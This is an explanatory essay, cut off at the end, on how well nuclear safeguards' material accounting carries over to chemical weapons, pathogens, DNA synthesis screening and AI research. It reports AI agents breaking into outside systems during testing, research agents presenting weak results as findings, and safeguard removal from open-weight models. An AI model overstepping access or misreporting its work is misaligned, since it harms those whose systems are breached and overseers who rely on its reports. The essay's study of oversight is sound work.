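The IAEA can at least state the weight of the uranium it can no longer verify in Iran. Governments would learn less from a similar figure for a stock of toxic chemicals, and almost nothing from one for a collection of bacteria. Neither chemicals nor bacteria have all four properties that let inspectors count uranium and plutonium.

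| Property | Fissile material | Toxic chemicals | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by every weapon route | Yes | No, many different chemicals are toxic | No, many different organisms cause disease |
| Hard to make | Yes | Partly, but many ordinary chemical plants are versatile | No, organisms reproduce themselves |
| Conserved in processing | Yes | No, reactions turn one chemical into another | No, organisms multiply and die |
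| Measurable by an outsider | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can take samples | Partly, a laboratory can identify an organism but the amount means little |

### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that member states comply. As with nuclear safeguards, states declare what they have and inspectors check the declarations.

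The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as those that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (ingredients for making other chemicals) that have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers toxic chemicals and precursors that industry makes in bulk.

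The Schedule 2 figures below come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and the others from the full text in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Schedule 2 figures cover what a plant produces, processes or consumes in a year, and the others cover only yearly production.

| Category | State must declare the plant above | OPCW may inspect the plant above |
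|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g, or any amount for protective purposes | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

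A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

These chemical thresholds only determine which plants a state has to declare and which ones inspectors can visit. A significant quantity, by contrast, is the loss that inspectors should be able to detect. The convention sets no general amount whose loss inspectors must detect, and no deadline for detecting it.

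The inspections are correspondingly lighter. A Schedule 2 plant site receives at most two routine inspections a year, with at least 48 hours' notice, and each lasts no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The IAEA, by comparison, checks unirradiated plutonium every month.

Reports also arrive later. A state has 90 days after the end of the year to declare each Schedule 2 plant's activities, so it may not report a batch made on 2 January until 31 March of the following year, almost 15 months later. The state must declare planned production in advance, which gives inspectors earlier notice of activities it is willing to disclose.

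### What the quantities show

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present, that production matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the declared chemical. They can examine records, storage areas, pipes, control equipment and waste, and they take samples.

Sampling provides the clearest evidence. If a laboratory identifies even a trace of a Schedule 1 chemical that the state did not declare, the declaration is wrong, and inspectors do not have to show that a missing amount exceeds measurement error. But a clean sample covers only the equipment they tested that day.

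Quantities of chemicals are harder to interpret than quantities of nuclear material because a reaction uses up one chemical to make another. The atoms survive, as uranium atoms do, but carbon and phosphorus are too common in ordinary products for anyone to control them from the mine onward. Inspectors therefore have to track particular molecules, and they can balance the account only if they know how much product the reaction should yield.

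Suppose a plant reports using 100 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical to make an industrial product, in a reaction that normally converts between 90 and 94% of it. The product that left the plant corresponds to 90 tonnes of the chemical. At a 90% yield, making it would have taken the full 100 tonnes, but at 94% it would have taken only about 96, leaving four for some other use. Inspectors can narrow the range with batch records and waste analysis, but the yield depends on running conditions that the operator knows much better than they do.

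Trade figures have a similar weakness. The OPCW compares the imports and exports that states declare, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The World Trade Organization notes that the declared amounts often failed to match, partly because governments had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. In 2008 the convention's members adopted a definition for declarations. The problem remains, since the current edition of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) contains further guidance on resolving discrepancies. The same edition lets states report their combined Schedule 3 quantities in kilotonnes, a unit five times the amount that opens a single plant to inspection.

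For plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, tonnage mainly indicates what the plant could do. According to a US regulation reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, states declare these plants to identify facilities that could produce chemical warfare agents or precursors. The category is very broad, although NACWC, India's authority for the convention, lists exceptions that include pure hydrocarbons and explosives. An inspector checks whether such a plant makes what its owner declared. There is no material balance to verify because the plant isn't supposed to hold any controlled material.

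Quantities can therefore help inspectors judge whether a plant's declared business makes sense. A factory that bought far more of a precursor than its sales could explain would have to account for the rest. But plausible figures do not rule out a loss large enough to matter for a weapon, and they give no information about a plant the state never declared.

### A ban that does not depend on the list

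Under Article II of the convention, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the schedules list it, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes, which another NACWC document reproduces, include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

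Chlorine, for example, appears on none of the schedules, because industry uses enormous amounts of it, including to treat drinking water. The convention still bans using it as a weapon, and that ban also covers poisons nobody has discovered yet.

For chemicals, quantity matters as evidence of intent. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of a nerve agent but would struggle to explain a tonne. Intent is harder to verify than a nuclear account. The IAEA does not have to establish what anyone did with missing plutonium. If a chemical has lawful uses, however, whether a stock is a weapon depends on its purpose, which inspectors can only infer from the amounts, equipment and paperwork.

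The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, before the convention entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The original schedules did not include them. In March 2018 somebody used one in an attempt to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. This was already an illegal use of a chemical weapon, because the general purpose criterion applied whether or not the schedules listed the chemical.

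The schedules took longer to change. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and Russia put forward its own. The convention's members approved additions to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019, the first change ever to the list. It took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General's formal notice (OPCW 2019). By then, more than two years had passed since the attack and at least 28 years since the agents were invented.

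According to Costanzi Research, a website on chemical weapons policy, listing the agents brought them under the convention's declaration and verification rules, which are strictest for Schedule 1. Before that, a government that made a small amount to test protective equipment did not have to report it as Schedule 1 production. The change bound every member state at once, whereas the IAEA could have added neptunium and americium only for governments that agreed.

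So a list can cover a new discovery only after other governments learn of it and agree on what to add. The legal ban applied throughout, but the routine reporting and inspection that might have given advance warning were missing for all those years.

### Why a balanced account of pathogens proves little

No international agency counts pathogens, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. The closest equivalent to a nuclear account is the set of records that some governments require their own laboratories to keep. The United States regulates certain dangerous organisms and toxins, which it calls select agents, and its list had more than 80 entries in 2009.

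In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a committee of the US National Research Council examined whether laboratories should keep count of pathogens and toxins. The committee thought a laboratory should know which agents it held and where they were, both for security and to warn emergency crews. But it questioned the value of measuring the quantity of a living organism, except when a laboratory acquired it or sent it elsewhere.

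Counting fails for pathogens because they grow. An organism multiplies about a thousandfold in ten doublings and about a millionfold in twenty, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much material the thief could eventually have. A thief who takes 80 g of plutonium at a time needs a hundred thefts to reach one SQ, but a thief can grow more of a living culture from a single small sample. No amount is safely below a threshold, so no useful SQ can be set.

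Counting containers also fails for pathogens because they grow. Somebody could remove a trace from a vial and leave the vial in the freezer, and the next inventory would find the same number of vials. The committee concluded that relying too heavily on such counts "leads to false security and is counter-productive". In a nuclear store, inspectors look for partial removal by weighing the can or measuring its radiation, and a loss too small for their instruments to detect is also too small to make a bomb. Those measurements would not reveal a trace missing from a vial of bacteria, and somebody could grow more from that trace.

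The committee treated toxins differently. A toxin is a poison that an organism produces, and it cannot reproduce itself. US rules required laboratories to record the initial and current amount of each toxin, with the quantity and date of every use, and the committee left that requirement in place. For living agents in storage, the rules required a record of the quantity acquired but not a running balance. Both kinds of material are biological and dangerous, but accounting for quantities makes sense only when the material is conserved.

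### The vials at Fort Detrick

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, did a large count in the same year. In a January 2009 spot check, staff found 20 samples of a virus in a box that should have held 16. The institute's commander suspended most select-agent work while staff went through all 335 freezers and refrigerators, from early February to late May.

An inventory at an Army lab found more than 9,200 vials that were not in its records, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. The lab's database listed about 70,000 items, so it held roughly 13% more than it had recorded. Most of the extra vials had belonged to researchers who had retired or moved on, and some dated from the Korean War. Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* quotes a memo in which the commander blamed earlier gaps on accounting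 and transcription errors, and on material that nobody reassigned when its owner left.

A nuclear inspector would call this a negative MUF, and at a store of sealed plutonium cans even one unexplained extra can would warrant an investigation. At Fort Detrick the surplus mostly reflected poor housekeeping. The count was still useful, because staff destroyed about half of the vials they found and entered the rest in the database. It also revealed material that the institute could not have protected properly without knowing it was there.

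The officials also reported that none of the 70,000 catalogued items was missing, but this result deserves less weight. Investigators concluded that staff had probably used up three vials noticed missing the year before. For plutonium, a full count followed by measurements would have been strong evidence against theft. Here the count showed only that the vials were present, not whether anyone had ever removed a sample from one.

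The Army nevertheless responded with more counting, including a yearly check of everything in the database. This check can catch a stolen vial or a careless entry, and it may make researchers keep better records. The committee objected to treating the result as proof that nothing had left the building.

### Controlling people, places and work

The National Research Council committee wanted laboratories to record which agents they held, where they stored them, who had access and when, and what the work was for, rather than the quantity of each agent. US rules already controlled much of this. An institution that works with select agents must register, write a security plan and accept inspections. Its staff must pass a check against criminal, immigration and terrorist databases before getting access. Some experiments also need advance approval.

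These controls depend on trusting the people who pass the checks. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before he could be tried, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who worked in the laboratory legitimately and would have been on a list of authorised people.

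One proposed remedy was the two-person rule from nuclear weapons work, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon and each person must be able to tell if the other does something wrong. The directors of the major US laboratories with the highest level of biological containment objected that a second person who was there only to watch could add stress and distraction and make accidents more likely. The National Research Council committee also doubted that an observer could recognise a suspicious step in such small and delicate work. It recommended contact with a second person where a risk assessment called for it, mainly for safety, and preferred electronic identity cards and entry logs for security.

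The committee did borrow one idea from nuclear security, where regulators apply stricter rules to more dangerous grades of material. It wanted the government to do the same by dividing the list of agents by risk, because a long uniform list draws attention away from the few that matter most. Dividing the list this way requires expert judgement about each organism, whereas regulators can start from enrichment and mass when they grade uranium, even if they disagree about where to set the threshold.

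### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Controls on laboratories do not cover someone who orders genetic material instead of taking it from a freezer. Companies make DNA and RNA from sequences that customers send, and researchers use these products every day. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens its orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

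Screening DNA orders is more like export licensing than material accountancy. The company checks what the sequence is and who is ordering it. The weight of the DNA is irrelevant, and nobody tries to account for how the customer uses it after delivery.

Nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the government first published guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, dates the resulting framework to April 2024 on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

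During the wait, supporters pressed for a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from June signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates, national security specialists and the heads of several AI companies. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law as well as a security reason, since firms that screen carefully have to compete with firms that save money by not doing so.

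The White House issued the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA chain), verify their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

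It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. With few exceptions, a certified machine must not run a job until an approved screening system has authorised it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will set the standards and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them. These tests verify a procedure. A good result is useful because it shows that a supplier catches the sequences the testers thought to include, but the tests have no equivalent of sigma-MUF to indicate how much might still get through.

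Choosing those sequences raises the same difficulty as the chemical schedules, because a list contains only the dangers that somebody has already identified. Under the earlier framework, suppliers were due to start judging sequences in October 2026 by what they do as well as by their resemblance to listed ones. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, by the lawyer Ashwin Ram (2026), pointed out that the government had still not issued its promised guidance less than two weeks before that date. Judging by function covers more than a list does, much as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals, but it is harder for companies to apply. AI-designed proteins have already exposed gaps in sequence screening, and patches followed.

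Specialists welcomed the November policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones and encourage trade-ins without requiring them. She regards screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

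The biggest gap in the rules is that privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from any supplier. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by all suppliers that sell to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

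Even that law would not cover a foreign supplier with no American customers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%, and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic, because foreign suppliers that want access to the American market might adopt screening without a treaty, and Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

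Large exporters will probably agree to screen orders to keep their market access, because they would lose more from exclusion than from the cost of screening. Small suppliers with only local customers don't have this incentive. Nuclear export controls can tolerate some leakage, since a buyer who obtains a few centrifuge parts still has to build a plant and find uranium to enrich. Screening can tolerate less, because one supplier outside the system may be enough to fill an order that all the others refused.

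## What can be verified when the capability is a discovery

A DNA supplier outside the screening system still has to make and ship a physical product. But the dangerous step could be an idea, such as a calculation or a procedure that fits in a short file. Once someone finds it, others can use it without taking anything from the finder.

| | 8 kg of plutonium metal stolen from a store | A file copied from a laboratory |
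|---|---|---|
| What the owner has left | 8 kg less than before | Everything |
| What a full inventory shows | A shortfall | No change |
| When the thief could be ready | 7–10 days after the theft, if well prepared | Depends on what else the thief needs |
| What a second weapon takes | Roughly another 8 kg | The same file |
| What recovery achieves | The thief no longer has the plutonium | The thief may have other copies, and remembers the contents |

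Copying a file doesn't change any of the amounts used to calculate material unaccounted for (MUF), so the account balances however many copies leave the building, and better instruments wouldn't help. Similarly, a government can number the copies of a secret report and count them every year, but finding every copy doesn't show whether anyone photographed a page.

The deadlines also fail, because they start from the date of a diversion. A second group can make the same discovery independently, without diverting anything, and then the deadline has no starting date.

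A state has to produce fissile material for every weapon it builds, and learning that a neighbour has separated plutonium doesn't give it any. A discovery has to be made only once, and others can then copy it. Nuclear weapons require both discovery and production, but their basic physics spread long ago, as the Nth Country Experiment suggested. Safeguards have worked as well as they have because production remained slow, expensive and visible.

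### Bostrom's easily made bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without that barrier. He asks what would have happened if, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb had turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery.

Szilard could have tried to keep the idea secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Confiscating all glass, metal and batteries would have meant giving up most of modern life.

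Bostrom generalises this into the hypothesis that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

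Bostrom's argument depends on how many people could use the discovery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even if they were certain to be caught. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and a system that stopped 99% of them would still miss more than 80. Nuclear safeguards can work with a much lower detection rate because they cover fewer than 200 governments, most of which have a lot to lose from exposure.

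He therefore argues that only two changes would protect against such discoveries in general. One is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. He illustrates this with a device that everyone wears around the neck, which records video and sound for software to check in real time. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's output. The other change is global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since a single state that refused could shelter an attacker. Governments might have only hours or days of warning about a dangerous discovery, so he says they would have to build the system beforehand, even if they kept it on standby.

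Bostrom concedes that the same system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Responding to an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Surveillance on this scale might also create more of the desperate people it is meant to stop.

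The software can raise an alarm only if somebody has told it which actions are dangerous. In Bostrom's example, the operators would have to describe the forbidden arrangement of glass, metal and battery, and the staff who reviewed the alarms would soon work out the recipe. The system would also miss any method its designers hadn't thought of.

The thought experiment is useful mainly as an extreme case, because it removes every physical barrier at once, while real discoveries usually weaken one or two. Its policy conclusion depends on how likely that case is, which neither Bostrom nor his critics have a way to estimate.

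### Two cases from nuclear physics

Bostrom would prefer that nobody develop laser enrichment. An enrichment method that needed less energy or a smaller site would weaken one of the main barriers to making weapon material, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that.

Laser enrichment would make undeclared plants harder to find, but it would leave most of the accounting system intact, because a state would still need uranium and inspectors could still measure what it had declared. Good accounting would therefore reduce the effect of such a discovery, though not eliminate it. The invented odds used earlier for a hidden reprocessing plant, a 50% chance of noticing the missing material and a 30% chance of finding the plant, can also be applied to a hidden enrichment plant. If lasers made the plant small enough to cut the chance of finding it to 10%, the overall chance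 of detection would fall from 65% to 55%. If the state secretly mined its own uranium, inspectors could rely only on the search for hidden sites, and the chance of detection could fall from 30% to 10%.

A pure fusion explosive would do more damage to the safeguards system. It would start fusion without the fission explosion that sets off existing hydrogen bombs, so it would need no uranium or plutonium. Its fuel would be heavy forms of hydrogen, which the IAEA's Statute doesn't list as nuclear material. A state could build one while all the nuclear material in its accounts was present and correctly measured.

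Nobody is known to have made a pure fusion weapon. The debate in the late 1990s was about whether research might lead to one. Jones and von Hippel (1998), in *The question of pure fusion explosions under the CTBT*, examined the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. There seemed to be wide agreement that it allows fusion experiments in which lasers or particle beams compress the fuel. Civilian and military laboratories in several countries were also pursuing other methods, which might release energy equivalent to as much as a few tons of TNT. Governments had never clearly settled whether the treaty allows these methods.

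Campaigners wanted to stop the work early. IEER's *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998), a press release from a US research group, argued that parts of the American and French programmes might breach the treaty and called for a moratorium. Peace Magazine's *Pure Fusion Weapons?* acknowledged that nobody had shown such weapons were feasible, but argued that the research already harmed disarmament by signalling that the nuclear powers meant to keep improving their arsenals.

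Almost three decades without a known pure fusion weapon suggest that the barrier to building one is high, but don't prove that it is permanent. If one became possible, the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear explosives would presumably still apply, much as the ban on chemical weapons covered Novichok before anyone listed it. But inspectors would have no fissile material to count. They would have to watch for large experimental machines and test explosions instead. These are easier to detect than knowledge of how to build the weapon, but monitoring them would help only as long as the weapon still required them.

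### How far instructions take a beginner

In both nuclear cases, someone who knows the discovery still has to build something. The same is probably true of most dangerous discoveries, and one large experiment has measured how hard the remaining work is for people who already have the instructions.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, working out the methods and choosing the materials themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to have access to only the ordinary internet and 77 to also have access to the best AI models of the time, with the models'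 safety filters switched off.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. AI users got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong advice on one of the harder tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

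The finding is easy to overstate. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and its range of plausible effects includes a doubling. The models are also more than a year old, and better ones might give fewer wrong answers. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have training.

The trial does show how much practical skill mattered. About 94% of the participants failed to finish, although they had the laboratory, the materials and the field's published knowledge. Outside a trial, a beginner would first have to obtain the equipment. But this protection weakens as more people try. If the same 6% succeeded among 1,000 people with similar access, about 60 would finish. A new discovery could also remove the difficult steps, and no trial of an existing method can measure that.

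### Equipment and ingredients

As long as a capability still requires something physical, inspectors can look for it. They would see machines, purchase records, export reports and electricity use. If everything matched, they could conclude that the declared equipment was in its declared place and had probably done roughly the work its owner reported. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is also a check on something physical that a capability requires.

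Verification works best when few places have the equipment. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, more than two for each place it covers. If 100,000 ordinary workshops had the necessary machine, the same effort would reach each one about once in 33 years. Bostrom likewise argues that governments can restrict an ingredient only if it isn't needed throughout the rest of the economy.

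A discovery can also make a good control obsolete by replacing the equipment that the control covers. In nuclear technology, for example, a search only for centrifuges would have missed Iraq's magnets. For AI, the obvious equipment to control is the specialised chip, which is still expensive and made by few companies.

### Research that laboratories declare

Inspectors could also check an earlier stage, the research itself. A laboratory would declare its projects, staff and budget, and inspectors would compare this with its notebooks, salaries and experimental records. If they matched, inspectors would know that most of the laboratory's paid work had gone into the projects it declared.

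Inspectors couldn't rule out a small amount of other work. Suppose 20 researchers each work 1,800 hours a year, or 36,000 hours together, and inspectors can account for that time to within 1%. That leaves 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work by one person. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk, so inspectors couldn't safely ignore any amount of unaccounted time.

Declarations also depend on somebody recognising what the work is for, which is partly why the Additional Protocol excludes basic research. A laboratory could accidentally discover a dangerous result in a project it had described honestly.

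AI systems could make staff numbers a worse guide to how much research a laboratory does, and the companies that build them say this has begun. Anthropic published a post on it, "When AI Builds Itself", in June 2026. In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Both companies have a commercial interest in such claims. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page technical document OpenAI published contains nothing about OpenAI's claim.

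Their own study is an independent check. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long task by itself. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

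The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When reviewers (also AI systems) criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers repeated the experiment on one of the papers.

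Two papers are a small sample, and graders who had spent months on a question might prefer their own approach. More capable models have also appeared since. The study is still better evidence than a company's announcement, because the questions were new and the graders knew the subject in detail.

Agents may still be able to make discoveries. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving something that a computer could score automatically, such as the speed of training a small AI model. Agents seem most likely to discover something new, whether useful or harmful, where success is easy to measure. Inspectors who wanted to follow such work would need records of what the agents did, because it wouldn't appear in payrolls or timesheets.

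### People who know

Specialists hold knowledge that isn't written down, so a government could keep track of them. Inspectors would see a list of their names, employers, travel and access rights, and could interview the people on it. If everyone on the list was doing their declared job, that would be some evidence against a large secret programme, because such a programme needs experienced staff.

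Interviews are most useful for reconstructing the past, as in South Africa, where the government wanted inspectors to believe it. A specialist with something to hide can lie, and no instrument can measure what a person knows.

Lists also go out of date as a discovery spreads. Bostrom thinks screening could help for the first few years, while only people with particular training and equipment can use the new method, but that it does little afterward. He estimates that halving the number of people motivated to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because for many possible technologies the remaining half would be more than enough to cause it.

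### Models and publications

A discovery may produce something inspectors can examine, such as a scientific paper or a trained AI model. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Inspectors could test the model, compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, and later use it to confirm that a company was still running the exact version they had tested.

A matching fingerprint proves that one copy is unchanged, but it doesn't show how many other copies exist or what their owners have done to them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the sharing platform Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run many of them on their own computers, where nobody can monitor the use. Gomes also cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

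Gomes argues that restricting such models may push users towards channels even harder to see, and he would rather build checks into the hardware. His evidence includes chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden AI tools at work. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not how much misuse the restrictions prevented. Checks in new hardware also wouldn't cover models already running on old machines.

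Testing has limits even for the copy at hand. The safety researcher Alex Mallen said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the tested settings. Testers who find a dangerous ability know that the model has it, but if they find none, they may have asked the wrong questions.

Publications are easier to check but reveal less. Anyone can read a published paper, including the people inspectors are worried about. If the people who make a discovery keep it secret, there is no paper for inspectors to read.

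### Conduct, watched from inside

The remaining option is to station outsiders inside laboratories to observe the work. They could read internal records, talk to staff and follow experiments as they run. Of all the methods, this is the most likely to reveal a discovery soon after someone makes it.

AI companies promised something close to this in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then pledged to let outside experts work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes their promised access as comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

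The terms were soon in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

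On 16 November OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI.

| Group | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
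| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI said the groups would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much more than outside testers usually get, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. The newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, adds that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

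Some of these limits have parallels in nuclear safeguards. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and states can likewise reject individual IAEA inspectors. Companies, like states, have secrets that inspectors don't need to publish. The larger difference is who decides what happens after a refusal. A state's duty to give access comes from a treaty, and the IAEA's Board can report the state to the Security Council. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the same organisation.

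Publicity is the evaluators' main protection. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers then learn that there is a gap but not what is in it, as they do from the IAEA's statement that it can't rule out diversion in Iran.

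A favorable report from these pilots would show that, within the agreed scope, capable outsiders had examined real records and found the company's account accurate. That is more than anyone could learn from a finished model. The report would provide much less evidence about the rest of the year. Evaluators can study older records to cover the time before they arrived, as inspectors use camera footage. But the IAEA uses its own tamper-resistant cameras, while the evaluators depend largely on logs that OpenAI keeps.

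They may also not have time to read them. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, gives this account in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with.

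Even a fully independent evaluator could pass on a dangerous discovery, because understanding it well enough to report it means learning it. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem, since they can measure plutonium without taking any away. The companies already worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors, and have discussed having employees watch them and barring them from working for two laboratories at once. If a discovery could kill many people, there would be a stronger case for letting in fewer outsiders, but also a greater need for someone to check.

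Embedded evaluators also see only the laboratories that admit them. They can't detect a secret laboratory, or a group that has copied a model and continued the work elsewhere. Finding either would again require tracking something physical that it couldn't work without.

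## Whether AI chips can be counted as fissile material is

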